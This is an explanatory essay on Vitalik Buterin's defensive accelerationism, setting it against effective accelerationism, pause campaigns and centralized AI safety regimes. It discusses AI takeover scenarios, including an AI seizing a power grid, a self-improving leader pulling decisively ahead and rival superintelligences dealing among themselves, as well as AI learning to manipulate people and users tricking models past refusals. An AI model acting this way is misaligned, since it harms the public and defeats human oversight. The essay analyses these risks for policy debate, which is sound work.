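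The median expert in the 2026 forecasting survey gives a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Buterin's fear is much more extreme: a regime that stays in power forever. But he has a reason to think such a regime could outlast earlier ones, which often fell when soldiers or officials changed sides.

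Getting AI to obey may not solve the whole problem. Perfect obedience would greatly reduce the risk that AI kills everyone, but it would also give a tyrant soldiers who never refuse an order.

### Merging with machines

Buterin wants humans to become superintelligent themselves, so that they don't have to choose between obeying machines and trying to control them. He describes a gradual path:

- **Tools that keep people involved.** An artist and an AI take turns improving a picture, so the artist does more than type one request. Buterin also likes a proposal called the Open Agency Architecture, which splits an AI's work into parts such as planning and acting, with human feedback in between.
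- **Brain-computer interfaces.** These would read signals from the brain and send information back, cutting the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds.
- **Enhanced and uploaded minds.** Biologists might improve the brain directly. Eventually, people might copy their minds onto computers and protect themselves by keeping backups.

Buterin admits that the later stages "get weird", but he thinks this path is safer for several reasons. If people give feedback at every stage, they have less incentive to hand long-term planning to an AI, so it has fewer chances to do something they never wanted. People would also keep a real say in the future. Developers would have something exciting and profitable to build, whereas he thinks the AI safety movement mostly tells them to stop. In the interview, he added that a large brain-computer industry would have its own reasons to argue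 against AI that is separate from humans.

Wiblin thinks merging will come too late. In 2024 he expected that dangerous AI could well arrive within five or ten years, before brain-computer interfaces were good enough to help. So far, brain implants have mainly helped paralyzed people use computers or speak, and scientists are still far from being able to upload a human mind.

Faster communication is not enough either. Suppose someone checking an AI's decisions spends ten seconds thinking about each one and two seconds reading and typing. An implant that cut the two seconds to two milliseconds would save only about a sixth of the time. Buterin imagines a superintelligence that thinks a thousand times faster than we do, which would do the same thinking in a hundredth of a second. A person could keep up only by thinking much faster, so Buterin's plan depends on its later, more speculative stages.

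The human part of a merged human-AI mind may be a burden. Wiblin compared such a mind to a flying machine built around a live bird, which would be slower than an ordinary airplane. Buterin replied in the 80,000 Hours interview that flight is easy to define, while intelligence includes the social and political skills that humans evolved to have. He added that developers already build AI "around a bird", because they train it on human-made text and video.

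The history of chess supports Wiblin's view. For some years after computers overtook the best players, a person working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but as the programs improved, the human partner stopped adding much. Social skills may take longer to lose their value, but AI can learn those too by training on human writing. Buterin concedes that competition might cause trouble even among uploaded people. He fears they could end up working constantly to pay for the computers that run them, and that the less conscious among them would have an advantage.

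Brain implants could also give the rich a lasting advantage, and whoever made them could read or alter people's thoughts. Buterin therefore wants a security-focused open-source movement to lead their development. He adds that people already have unequal access to tools such as ChatGPT, and that independent superintelligence would make all these problems worse.

Nielsen doubts that open source would help most people. Anyone may rewrite an open-source web browser, but very few people have the skill and time, so the rest have to accept what the developers provide. He expects this dependence to grow as technology becomes part of people's bodies. A superintelligent assistant could rewrite the software on request, but he thinks most people would struggle to specify what they wanted, because doing so is a skill in itself, as it is in film directing.

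An early reader of the essay objected to starting with the brain, arguing that someone who wants to preserve human values should begin with people's lives as they are and first do no harm. Uploading also makes d/acc's other work more urgent, because an uploaded person would depend entirely on computer security, and a backup could restore a deleted mind but couldn't undo the theft of a copy.

### Too much alarm, or too little action?

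Some critics think AI is an ordinary technology and that talk of extinction distracts from the harm it already does. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports their concern about discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. When researchers at University College London (UCL) asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI, existential risk was not the main answer, according to UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* That result is compatible with the other surveys, because someone can see a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation.

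Buterin agreed in the 2024 interview that AI had "absolutely been a tool" so far. His case rests on the trend of AI passing tests that people had thought only humans could pass. But facial recognition and obedient robots would be enough for the tyranny he fears, even if AI is not a new kind of mind, so people who reject the extinction argument still have a reason to treat some uses of AI with special care.

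Other critics accept his premises but think d/acc doesn't go far enough. One early reader shared Nielsen's worry about threats that leave no time to respond, since a hostile superintelligence might not give people a second chance. Another worried that AI would undermine d/acc. An AI can learn to manipulate people by trying many messages and keeping those that work. Training an AI to protect people from manipulation is much harder, because someone first has to decide which kinds of persuasion are legitimate. The same reader expected AI to give large organizations an advantage, since many copies of one AI could work together more easily than separate people or companies.

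Nielsen's view of d/acc depends partly on whether there are "recipes for ruin" to be discovered, his term for easily made technologies that could destroy civilization. If there are none, d/acc seems very sensible to him, but if there are some, he considers it a good start that is "not nearly sufficient", because the only workable protection may be to keep everyone from learning them. d/acc has no method for doing that, and an open-source movement would find it especially hard. Superintelligence makes the problem more urgent because it could discover such recipes much sooner than people would.

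Many AI researchers now want more than defense. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Buterin acknowledged in the 2023 essay that his list of defensive technologies did not deal with superintelligence. He told Wiblin in an interview that superintelligence might be five, 50 or 500 years away, so people should prepare for each possibility. Even if it were only five years away, he thought long-term projects would help people decide how to use any extra time they gained. But defensive technologies such as air filters and better passports would not gain them that time, and he had not yet settled on a way to do it.

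## How does d/acc differ from effective accelerationism?

Buterin told supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc) that d/acc is a more selective and intentional "subspecies" of their movement. The two camps agree about much of the past, including the harm done by delaying technology. They disagree about whether anyone needs to choose the direction of technology from here, and whether superintelligence could end badly for people.

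### The physics behind e/acc

e/acc began in 2022 among a small group of mostly anonymous Twitter accounts. Its best-known founder posted as "Beff Jezos", a play on the name of Amazon's founder. A few days after Buterin published his essay, Forbes identified him as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. According to Lonsdale, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, Verdon led work on quantum deep learning at Google X, the company's laboratory for ambitious projects, and then founded Extropic, a computer hardware startup. Lonsdale says he started e/acc to counter the "degrowth and doomer movements".

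Verdon and another anonymous writer, bayeslord, set out effective accelerationism in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from thermodynamics. Living things survive by capturing free energy (energy that can do useful work) and giving it off as heat. They see civilization as the same process on a larger scale. They think physics favors civilizations that capture more energy and grow, and that people should help this along instead of resisting it.

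The physics comes from results called fluctuation theorems, which the physicist Jeremy England has used to study how life might have begun. In a simple case, they compare the chance of a process with the chance of its exact reverse:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

Q is the heat the process gives off, T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is a constant of nature. When a cell splits one molecule of ATP, its fuel, it gets about 20 kT of energy. A process that gives off that much heat is e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely as its reverse. Matter that gives off heat as it forms a new structure therefore rarely reverses the change. England suggested that matter with a steady supply of outside energy may, under some conditions, drift toward arrangements that absorb that energy well.

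That hypothesis about molecules gives e/acc little support. The formula compares a process only with its own reverse, so it doesn't show that a growing civilization is more likely than a stagnant one. It also gives no reason to want the more likely outcome. For example, a forest fire gives off heat much faster than a living forest does, but that doesn't make the fire desirable.

Connor Leahy, who led the AI safety company Conjecture, pressed Verdon on this in a 2024 debate. Verdon said that e/acc was about maximizing free energy, not entropy (roughly, disorder). Leahy asked whether its supporters should then want to trigger "false vacuum" collapse, a hypothetical event that would release enormous energy and destroy everything in its path. Some listeners thought the question was in bad faith, while others thought it was fair because Verdon so often says that physics supports his ideas.

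The other half of the doctrine is about markets, and it doesn't depend on the physics. Prices combine what millions of people know, investors move money toward whatever works, and companies that waste resources fail. Verdon and bayeslord see this process as a kind of intelligence that is better at finding good technologies than any planner. Andreessen praises the same process as the "techno-capital machine", and his manifesto lists both men's pseudonyms among its "patron saints". Verdon and bayeslord also expect intelligence to move into machines, and they welcome this as the next stage of life.

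Buterin also hopes that people will eventually be able to upload their minds, so he doesn't object to minds made of silicon. But he sees the universe very differently from effective accelerationists. In about a billion years the Sun will probably make the Earth too hot for life, and he asks whether the Sun will give any thought to "the genocide that it is going to cause". To him, humans are "the brightest star" because they are the only known thing that sometimes tries to work out what is good and act on it. If physical processes operate without regard for what happens to us, we can't use their tendencies to decide what future to aim for.

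### Common ground

Buterin writes that he sympathizes with e/acc in many contexts. His main example is slow drug approval, which he blames on excessive caution at the US Food and Drug Administration.

Buterin shares the accelerationists' belief that superintelligence is coming. He thinks only a world government that could find every small group experimenting on its own computers could prevent it forever. Accelerationists usually conclude that people should get on with building it, while Buterin concludes that humans should merge with machines.

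He also admires e/acc's appeal to developers. He sums up its message to them as "you're already a hero just the way you are" and hopes that d/acc's more selective call to build can compete with it.

Both camps fear concentrated power but expect it to come from different places. Accelerationists see AI safety rules as the most likely route to tyranny. If a government requires a license to train a powerful model, only large companies can afford the lawyers to get one. The few license holders then have the strongest AI and no rivals, which is close to the outcome the rules were meant to prevent. Enforcing the rule also means monitoring who uses powerful computers and for what.

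Buterin takes seriously the danger that regulation will concentrate power, but he thinks private companies can concentrate it too. Modern technology tends to send everyone's data and payments through a few choke points, and whoever runs one can use it to gather information, manipulate results or shut people out. Email became concentrated without any licensing law, a case that someone worried only about regulators would miss.

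### Who chooses the direction?

Buterin argues that progress needs steering, and cites the ozone layer, clean air and solar power as cases where he thinks people decided to fix a problem and did. Nuclear power is a good counterexample for accelerationists, because there people steered deliberately and with good intentions, but in the wrong direction. Under public pressure, Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023 while still burning coal, which is far deadlier than nuclear power per unit of electricity and much worse for the climate.

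The German case shows that steering can fail, but not that markets would have done better on their own. Coal was cheap largely because its users didn't pay for the damage it did. Although profit is a good guide to what customers will pay for, it doesn't reliably reflect benefits or harms to everyone else.

Andreessen's manifesto contains some evidence for this, though he uses it to praise markets. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create, and the rest goes to society. But if the share is that small, it could easily vary between inventions. If an air filter would bring people $100 million in benefits and its maker could keep $1 million, while a mobile game would bring $10 million and its maker could keep $3 million, a company that follows profit will make the game. Protective technology often has this problem, because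 people who never catch a disease don't know who protected them from it.

e/acc also has trouble with its claim that nobody can stop acceleration. If that were true, regulation would be harmless and there would be no need for a movement against it. A supporter could reply that governments have a brake but no steering wheel: they can slow technology down, but they don't know enough to choose where it should go. This is a better argument, and it is right about many products, since no official could have planned the smartphone industry. It is less convincing for vaccines or secure software, where people know quite well what they need protection from.

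Verdon has left some room for exceptions. A listener's notes, *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, record that after a long exchange he agreed that it might be right to ban some technologies. *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* calls the more reasonable persona he showed there "the Good Jezos". This position is closer to Buterin's than e/acc's slogans are. If some technologies should be banned, someone has to decide which ones, and Verdon and Buterin are then arguing about whether AI is one of them.

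### Polytheistic AI

Many opponents of a single, global AI project propose to reduce the risk of AI through what Buterin calls polytheistic AI, in which many companies and people build AIs of similar power so that none can dominate the others. If one AI tried to seize a country's power grid, for example, the others could help stop it. The idea suits e/acc because it makes faster and wider development a form of safety.

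Buterin finds it interesting but doubts that the balance would last, partly because of his experience with Ethereum. The validators that run the network each use a program called a client. Several teams write clients that follow the same rules, so the network can survive a bug in one of them. Ethereum treats a block of transactions as final once validators with two-thirds of the deposited currency have voted for it. If validators with more than that share all used the same faulty client, they could make a false record final on their own.

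One Ethereum client, Prysm, used to have a share of more than 70 percent. Developers and volunteers publicized the danger and urged operators to switch, and by November 2023 its share had fallen below 45 percent. A bug in Prysm could then no longer make a false record final, but it could still stop the network from making anything final, because the other clients together had less than two-thirds. Buterin describes Ethereum as an attempt at an old libertarian dream, in which social pressure replaces government antitrust regulators. He thinks this has worked to some extent, but only because people kept applying that pressure.

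Later events support him. By the end of 2025, about half of the network was running a different client, Lighthouse. Geth, the most popular program for another part of a validator's job, still had about four-fifths of its market when Buterin wrote. Ethereum was also an easy place to try this, because an operator can switch clients in an afternoon without losing income and everyone involved wants the network to survive. But an AI company that held back to let its rivals catch up would lose customers.

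The comparison is unfair to polytheistic AI in one respect. Clients are free, so their makers gain little by taking users from the leader, while AI companies compete fiercely for one another's customers. Buterin answers that many markets have turned out to be natural monopolies anyway.

His other reason for doubt is that AI may improve itself. In the 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained that if every AI grows exponentially, one that starts 10 percent ahead stays 10 percent ahead, but if growth is faster than exponential, that percentage grows.

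For example, suppose an AI's growth rate is proportional to its ability, because better AIs do better AI research. At ability 1 it improves at a rate of 100 percent a year, and at ability 2 the rate is 200 percent. An AI that starts at ability A₀ has ability A₀ / (1 − A₀t) after t years.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.1 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 6 months | 2.4 | 2.0 | 22% |
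| 9 months | 6.3 | 4.0 | 57% |
| 10.5 months | 29.3 | 8.0 | 267% |

Less than two weeks later, the formula gives the leader infinite ability, so the assumption has to fail before then. But a small lead can become decisive very late and suddenly, leaving rivals almost no time to respond. Buterin's worst case is a single leap, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by 100, which its discoverer could use to find all the other improvements first. He argues that once AIs are more powerful than people, no outside force could restore the balance the way Ethereum's community did.

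Accelerationists can reasonably reply that an AI needs chips, electricity and time for experiments, and it can't get these just by thinking faster. Rivals also learn from the leader by hiring its staff, reading its papers and training their own models on its model's answers. The table leaves all of this out. If followers can copy quickly enough, the gap may stay small even when everyone's progress is speeding up. But a leader that expected to pull ahead would have good reason to stop publishing and keep its best model to itself, which would leave rivals much less to copy.

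Effective accelerationists can also argue that licensing deliberately creates a monopoly, while open competition only risks one. This argument should matter to Buterin, who strongly distrusts monopolies. It is a good reason to reject a badly designed license, but it doesn't show that open competition is safe.

Even a stable balance might not protect people. In the late nineteenth century the European powers were strong enough to keep one another in check, yet they divided most of Africa among themselves with little regard for the people who lived there. Rival superintelligences could likewise find it easier to make deals with each other than to defend humans who have nothing to offer them. Buterin makes the milder point that even if polytheistic AI worked and lasted, people would still be pets with several owners.

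### The debate in 2026

Buterin and Verdon discussed their differences for over an hour and a half on March 25, 2026, in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a podcast episode from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's investment firm. Eddy Lazzarin, a16z crypto's chief technology officer, and Shaw Walters, the founder of the AI company Eliza Labs, joined them. Lazzarin was not neutral about slowing AI down, since a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) lists an episode of his called "The Case Against an AI Pause".

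The central question was whether anyone can steer acceleration. The speakers also discussed the biggest risks of AI, whether slowing it down is realistic or even desirable, how humans can stay relevant, and what the next 10, 100 and 1,000 years might bring.

They spent more than 20 minutes on thermodynamics, entropy and civilization before turning to what a16z crypto calls "the core disagreement". They then spent 18 minutes on open source, open hardware and AI that runs on people's own devices, and about eight on slowing AI. The two programs are closest on open technology. Supporters of both want people to have AI that no company can take away, though Buterin wants this because it protects people's independence, while e/acc supporters also want it because it speeds up progress.

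BitcoinEthereumNews' *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, a secondhand account of the exchange, presents it mainly as a dispute about how to prevent a monopoly. According to the article, Buterin thinks one company or government controlling the most advanced AI would be as dangerous as a nuclear monopoly, and he would use cryptography as a check. For example, a company could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it was running the model inspectors had tested, without publishing the model.

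In the same account, Verdon answers that broad competition spreads power faster than regulation or any special technical design can concentrate it, and that slowing down to build safeguards might let less scrupulous developers get ahead. According to BitcoinEthereumNews, he and other accelerationists also worry that decentralized oversight would be too slow, because a vote among the holders of a cryptocurrency can take weeks while AI changes constantly. Rich companies could also buy enough of the currency to win the vote. Buterin can hardly dismiss that objection, since one wealthy voter outweighed an entire side in Ethereum's own vote in 2016.

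The account's most serious criticism of d/acc is that cryptography can prove things about a model but can't provide the computers needed to build one. Training one of the most advanced models takes tens of thousands of specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, and a few companies make the chips and own the large data centers.

This is a problem for Verdon too, because years of very fast progress have left those chips in a few hands. Falling prices spread AI widely, but mostly last year's AI. If power depends on having the newest model, acceleration could give each person a better assistant every year while the same few companies stayed ahead. The internet is a warning, according to the account, because it spread control over information for a while before a handful of platforms took much of it back.

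### Is d/acc a subspecies of e/acc?

Buterin's label fits if his summary of e/acc is right. He describes the movement as appreciating the huge benefits of technological progress and wanting to bring them sooner. By that definition he belongs to it, apart from his caution about superintelligence, and so do many people who are unfamiliar with the movement's ideas about thermodynamics.

D/acc's accelerationist label doesn't fit the doctrine that Verdon and bayeslord wrote down. They trust markets to choose the direction of technology, and they welcome machines as the heirs of humanity. Buterin thinks people have to choose that direction, and he wants humans to remain in charge. His call to be "selective and intentional" contradicts their belief that the process works best when nobody directs it. He more or less admits this when he tells libertarians that d/acc is more critical of the "techno-capital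 machine" than they may be used to.

The label was partly an invitation, like Buterin's remarks to effective altruists and solarpunks. The invitation is honest for people who joined e/acc out of frustration with slow drug approvals or a dislike of pessimism, because they would have to give up very little to adopt d/acc. They could work happily with Buterin on open-source vaccines or private AI for laptops.

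Supporters of d/acc and e/acc would stop cooperating over a plan to train a much more powerful AI as soon as possible. An e/acc supporter would see the plan as progress and a way to keep up with rivals. Buterin would want to know whether people could still control the resulting AI. In 2025 he proposed a way to temporarily cut the world's AI computing power if people needed more time to find out.

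## Why does d/acc object to pause campaigns and centralized safety regimes?

People who fear superintelligence usually want either to pause its development or to let one trusted body build it on everyone's behalf. Buterin objects to pause campaigns mainly on practical grounds, arguing that they give developers nothing to do and that delay does harm. He objects on principle to centralized safety regimes, which reserve the most powerful AI for one or a few approved bodies, because he thinks they could create a power that nobody could remove.

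### The trouble with "stop"

In 2023 Buterin summed up the AI safety movement's message to developers as "you should just stop". A programmer who agreed could switch to alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend, but Buterin thought the economic incentives to do so were missing. That argument is weaker now because the leading AI companies pay alignment researchers very well. His point about recruitment holds up better, because engineers leave exciting work more readily if they have something else to build.

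He also asks what the extra time is for. In the 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that people who want to delay AI should explain how they want the transition to superintelligence to happen eventually, and what humans would do afterward. Someone who wants ten years to learn how to control AI has a good answer to at least the first part. But if chipmakers kept improving their products during those years and nobody made progress on control, the problem would still be unsolved when the pause ended, and computers would be much faster.

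Acting too early is another risk. Buterin said that an ideal world government could safely respond too soon, but that real politicians who did so would have "cried wolf" and turned many people against them. For example, laboratories ignored the open letter of March 2023 and no catastrophe followed, so people who had dismissed the letter could feel vindicated, even if its signers were mostly worried about later systems. Buterin saw some merit in the British government's approach in 2024, which was to regulate little and build up the expertise to test models, so that it could act sensibly at a critical moment. He admitted that there might be no clear signal that this moment had come.

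Buterin does not oppose delay in general. In May 2024 he wrote that superintelligence was very risky, that "we should not rush into it", and that people should push back against anyone who tried. He also called for no "$7T server farms", a reference to the $7 trillion Sam Altman reportedly hoped to raise for AI chips, according to CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin says Sam Altman should not get $7 trillion funding*. In the same remarks he supported stricter rules for large models than for small ones. He counted a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as small, because he ran such models himself, and one with 405 billion as large.

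He worried that many proposed rules would eventually treat every model as large. A limit set at a fixed amount of computing power could easily do this. If home computers double in power every two years, they will reach a limit set at 32 times their current power in ten years.

### What pause advocates reply

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes one of the bluntest cases for stopping. It predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and argues that only an aggressive response from governments can prevent this.

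They don't discuss d/acc in making this case, but one of their examples is awkward for it. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against a professional at the board game Go to never losing one against the strongest. If AI improved that quickly at hacking or designing viruses, defenders would have about a year to prepare for an opponent unlike any they had faced. Putting clean air in every school takes longer than that. The defenses would also have to work the first time, against something that could look for weaknesses their designers had missed. Go is an unusually favorable case for AI, though, because a computer can play millions of games against itself, whereas an AI that designs viruses has to wait for laboratory results.

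Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, rejects the complaint that "stop" leaves people with nothing to do. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and should ideally quit and tell others to stop too. He thinks resignations from the major laboratories clearly help raise the alarm, and that each advance in AI shortens the time left. On this view, an engineer who resigns has already contributed to defense, even without a new project.

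Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander both want a global pause, but they disagree about whether safety-minded laboratories should race ahead if nobody else will stop. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply to Buterin in which Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments.

These replies are strong against anyone who offers defensive technology instead of a pause. Buterin does not quite do that, since he conceded in 2023 that his list left superintelligence unsolved, and in 2025 he proposed a temporary pause himself. The two approaches also help each other, because a pause gives slow projects such as vaccine factories time to finish, and working on those projects makes use of the pause.

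Pause campaigners have since improved their explanation of what a delay is for. The 2023 letter had asked for six months, regardless of what anyone learned in that time. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement that instead called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

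By September 2026, support for slowing AI development had spread well beyond campaigners. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly. According to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the call, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. Later that month, world leaders at the United Nations urged restraint in the race to superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions to follow (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*). Buterin had thought "stop" would have little appeal to AI developers, but some of the most powerful of them were now asking for a slowdown, if not a stop.

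### Delay or monopoly?

In November 2023 Buterin ran nine online polls asking people to choose between letting a single group have highly advanced AI ten years before everyone else and delaying it by ten years for all. He used three platforms and three possible monopolists: a corporation, a government and a multinational body. A majority preferred the delay in every poll, by at least two to one in seven of them.

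Buterin admits that each poll was small, but he thinks the uniform results make up for it. A fluke is unlikely, since delay would win all nine polls only once in 512 tries if people were evenly split. But repeating a poll doesn't correct a bias that all nine share. The respondents chose to take part, and many presumably follow Buterin because they like cryptocurrency, which appeals to people who would rather not trust a central authority. Some may also have voted on more than one platform.

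Buterin also ruled out a third option, giving the technology to everyone at once, by asking people to assume that it was too dangerous for that. The polls therefore show that his followers prefer a delay to a monopoly, but not whether any of them want a delay for its own sake. Voting for a ten-year wait also had no consequences for the respondents. Someone with a disease that AI might help to cure could view such a wait differently.

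Buterin draws two different lessons from the result. Early in the essay, he worries about the vote for delay because he suspects that people no longer appreciate how harmful it is to lose a decade of progress. Later, he warns anyone who wants to regulate AI that the vote shows people don't trust any particular institution with a monopoly. The second lesson has better support, since even the multinational body lost the vote.

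He wonders whether banning the most advanced AI research might be more popular than licensing it. The ban could exempt biomedical AI, and any models that remained legal would have to be open source, which would reduce the profit motive and give more people access. He calls the idea paradoxical, since a ban is stricter than licensing, but people might prefer it because it applies to everyone, whereas licensing leaves somebody in possession of the dangerous technology.

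Buterin put this as a question, and his own polls are not enough to answer it. The broad support for the 2025 statement counts in his favor, and so does a poll that the Future of Life Institute commissioned that year. Of the 2,000 American adults polled, 64 percent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. However, the institute campaigns for that position, and its poll did not compare a ban with a license.

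A ban would still require some central authority, because someone has to inspect the data centers and punish violators. But inspectors who make sure nobody has a superintelligence hold much less power than an organization that owns the only one.

### Three routes to a single power

Buterin thinks the default plan of many people who worry about AI amounts to a minimal world government. His closest example is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.) MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis left open how to make this politically feasible.

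Buterin objects to what would happen if MAGIC succeeded. A consortium with the world's only superintelligence could out-plan any army and outcompete any company, and its members would already have agreed to stop everyone else from catching up. The member governments would formally be in charge, but they would depend on the consortium's own AI to understand what the consortium was doing, and a country that disliked the result would have no alternative. He concludes that MAGIC would have a natural path to becoming a world government, whether or not anyone intended it.

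Supporters of a "pivotal act" want to avoid permanent rule by an AI. They would build an AI to do one thing that makes the world safer, then shut down and leave humans in charge. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin imagined telling it to complete the whole d/acc program and burn every chip factory, which would give people a couple more decades. Such an AI might be easier to build and to agree on than one that governs forever.

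In his example, a few people would decide, without asking anyone, to burn every chip factory, which would be an act of war against several countries. The plan would also depend on them getting the AI's instructions exactly right and then giving up the most powerful tool in history. The result might be the kind of world that d/acc supporters want, but for a while those few people would hold the kind of power that d/acc supporters most want to prevent.

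Buterin thinks licensing rules, though much milder than a pause, have met resistance because people don't want anyone to monopolize something as powerful as AI. He grants that the rules may lower the risk of extinction, but fears that they also make a permanent, centralized tyranny more likely.

Licensing is the weakest of the three cases. Governments license airlines and drug companies without creating a world power, and a national scheme for AI would probably leave several competing companies, subject to courts and elections. The concern is more serious for a worldwide scheme. A researcher who had worked for leading AI companies quit in September 2026 with a warning about the danger to humanity, and Blueprint for Free Speech's *Out of control* describes industry insiders demanding enforceable treaties and a global licensing regime for superintelligence. An office that could license or refuse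 every superintelligence project would look more like MAGIC, though it still would not own the AI.

Buterin fears a single power partly for international reasons. He told Wiblin that people may accept the idea of their own government running the world, but should imagine rolling dice to pick a major government, which might be the American, Russian or Chinese one. Even someone who trusted the United States could not know who would lead it, and betting markets at the time gave Trump a 52 percent chance of winning the next election and Joe Biden 35 percent. He added that this distrust isn't limited to libertarians, since many countries restrict American technology partly because they fear being spied on.

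### The OpenAI board

Buterin cites OpenAI as a small, recent example of power in a few hands. The company needed investors' money, but a nonprofit board controlled it and could dismiss its chief executive if the pursuit of profit became dangerous. Buterin accepts that the founders meant well. But he saw Altman's firing as five unaccountable people making a momentous decision on secret information. He remarks that the board handled it so badly that the employees formed a sort of labor union and sided with their billionaire boss.

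He called the arrangement "an abject failure" and complained that far too many plans to save the world involve giving a small group extreme, opaque power and hoping they use it wisely. The episode is good evidence that people will not defer to such a group just because its purpose is safety. Even if the directors had excellent reasons, hardly anyone could check them.

It is less clear that the board had too much power. Microsoft had offered the employees jobs, and the board could not stop them from leaving. Someone who favors central control could reasonably conclude that a safety board needs more authority, because staff and investors overrode this one. Buterin could answer that the public was lucky to have a way out. The staff of a worldwide monopoly would have no rival laboratory to join, and the rest of the world would have even less influence over it.

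### The case for central control

Buterin himself set out the main arguments for central control in the 80,000 Hours interview. If only one organization runs the most dangerous AI, there is a better chance of switching it off in an emergency. A single project can also take its time, while five rivals who each expect the winner to take over the world will keep cutting corners. Wiblin added that countries would feel less pressure to rush AI into their armies. He regarded concentrated power as a serious danger, though perhaps one worth accepting, and said that the people he knew who favored centralization had not wanted it at first, but came to it because they thought open access would lead to massive misuse.

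Their worry about misuse is partly arithmetic. If n groups can each cause a catastrophe, and each has an independent chance p of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Here p is one in 1,000, and the last column supposes that defenses stop 99 out of every 100 attempts:

| Groups with access | Chance without defenses | Chance with defenses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
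| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |

Wide access to powerful AI is close to suicidal without defenses, but very good defenses would make a thousand groups with access no more dangerous than ten would be without them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether defenses that good are possible, especially against superintelligence, and whether they will be ready in time. Buterin's opposition to central control depends on the success of the rest of his program more than he usually acknowledges.

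The table makes a single group look so safe because it counts only catastrophes and omits the chance that the group becomes a tyranny. Someone who put that chance at 2 percent a year would prefer a thousand well-defended groups to one monopolist. Nobody has good evidence for either number. Wiblin suspected that people rely instead on their general trust in authority. He attributed his own to growing up in Australia in the 1990s and 2000s under a fairly benevolent government, and Buterin replied that he himself was from Russia.

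Wiblin said he didn't know what safety policy would satisfy people who distrust every authority. Buterin suggested exempting models that run on ordinary computers and keeping the aims of AI safety narrow. He thinks countries accepted the United Nations in part because it was fairly weak and did not try to settle every question of human rights at once. Nuclear inspections can be quite intrusive, but governments tolerate them because inspectors look only for nuclear weapons. He said nobody has found a similarly clear limit for AI that would assure people that powers granted for safety won't be used for something else.

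### "AI safety" as a claim to rule

By 2026 Buterin was more worried about actual companies and governments than about hypothetical consortiums. In February the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its bans on military use of its AI for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. DL News reported that Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" or to invoke a law that gives the government sweeping power over industry. Buterin took Anthropic's side. According to an article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, he wrote that people working on such weapons and surveillance should ideally have only the open-weight models that everyone else has. He knew this would never fully happen but thought that getting even 10 percent closer would be worthwhile.

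A few weeks later Buterin criticized Anthropic, which had complained that competitors were training their models on Claude's answers and had said that open models without proper safeguards were dangerous. He asked, in effect, why Anthropic should decide which safeguards are good enough. He feared that "AI safety" would become indistinguishable from the belief that "our company/our country deserves to run the world", according to MEXC's *Can ‘AI safety’ be used as a global dominance tool?* (2026). He also pointed out that safety laws tend to exempt national security agencies. Such exemptions cover some of the people most likely to use AI as a weapon, such as armies.

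His positions in February and March are consistent, because Anthropic was refusing to help a government watch its citizens in the first dispute and setting terms for its competitors in the second.

On March 13 Buterin also distanced himself from the Future of Life Institute. In 2021 he had given it a large share of his Shiba Inu coins, expecting it to sell them for $10 million to $25 million before the price collapsed. It got about $500 million, according to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*. The institute had shown him a plan that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, but later focused mainly on political and cultural campaigns. It told him that advanced AI was now much closer and that someone had to counter the AI companies' lobbying money (CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*).

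Buterin feared that well-funded political campaigns could lead to solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile". His example was the institute's approach to engineered diseases, which relied mainly on making AI models and DNA-making machines refuse dangerous requests. People can trick a model into answering or retrain it not to refuse. He argued that if refusals are the main protection, every model without them becomes a threat, so campaigners may next want to ban open-source AI and then help one "good-guy" company dominate the world. He warned that this would "make the rest of the world your enemy". He had recently committed about $40 million of his own money to alternatives such as secure hardware.

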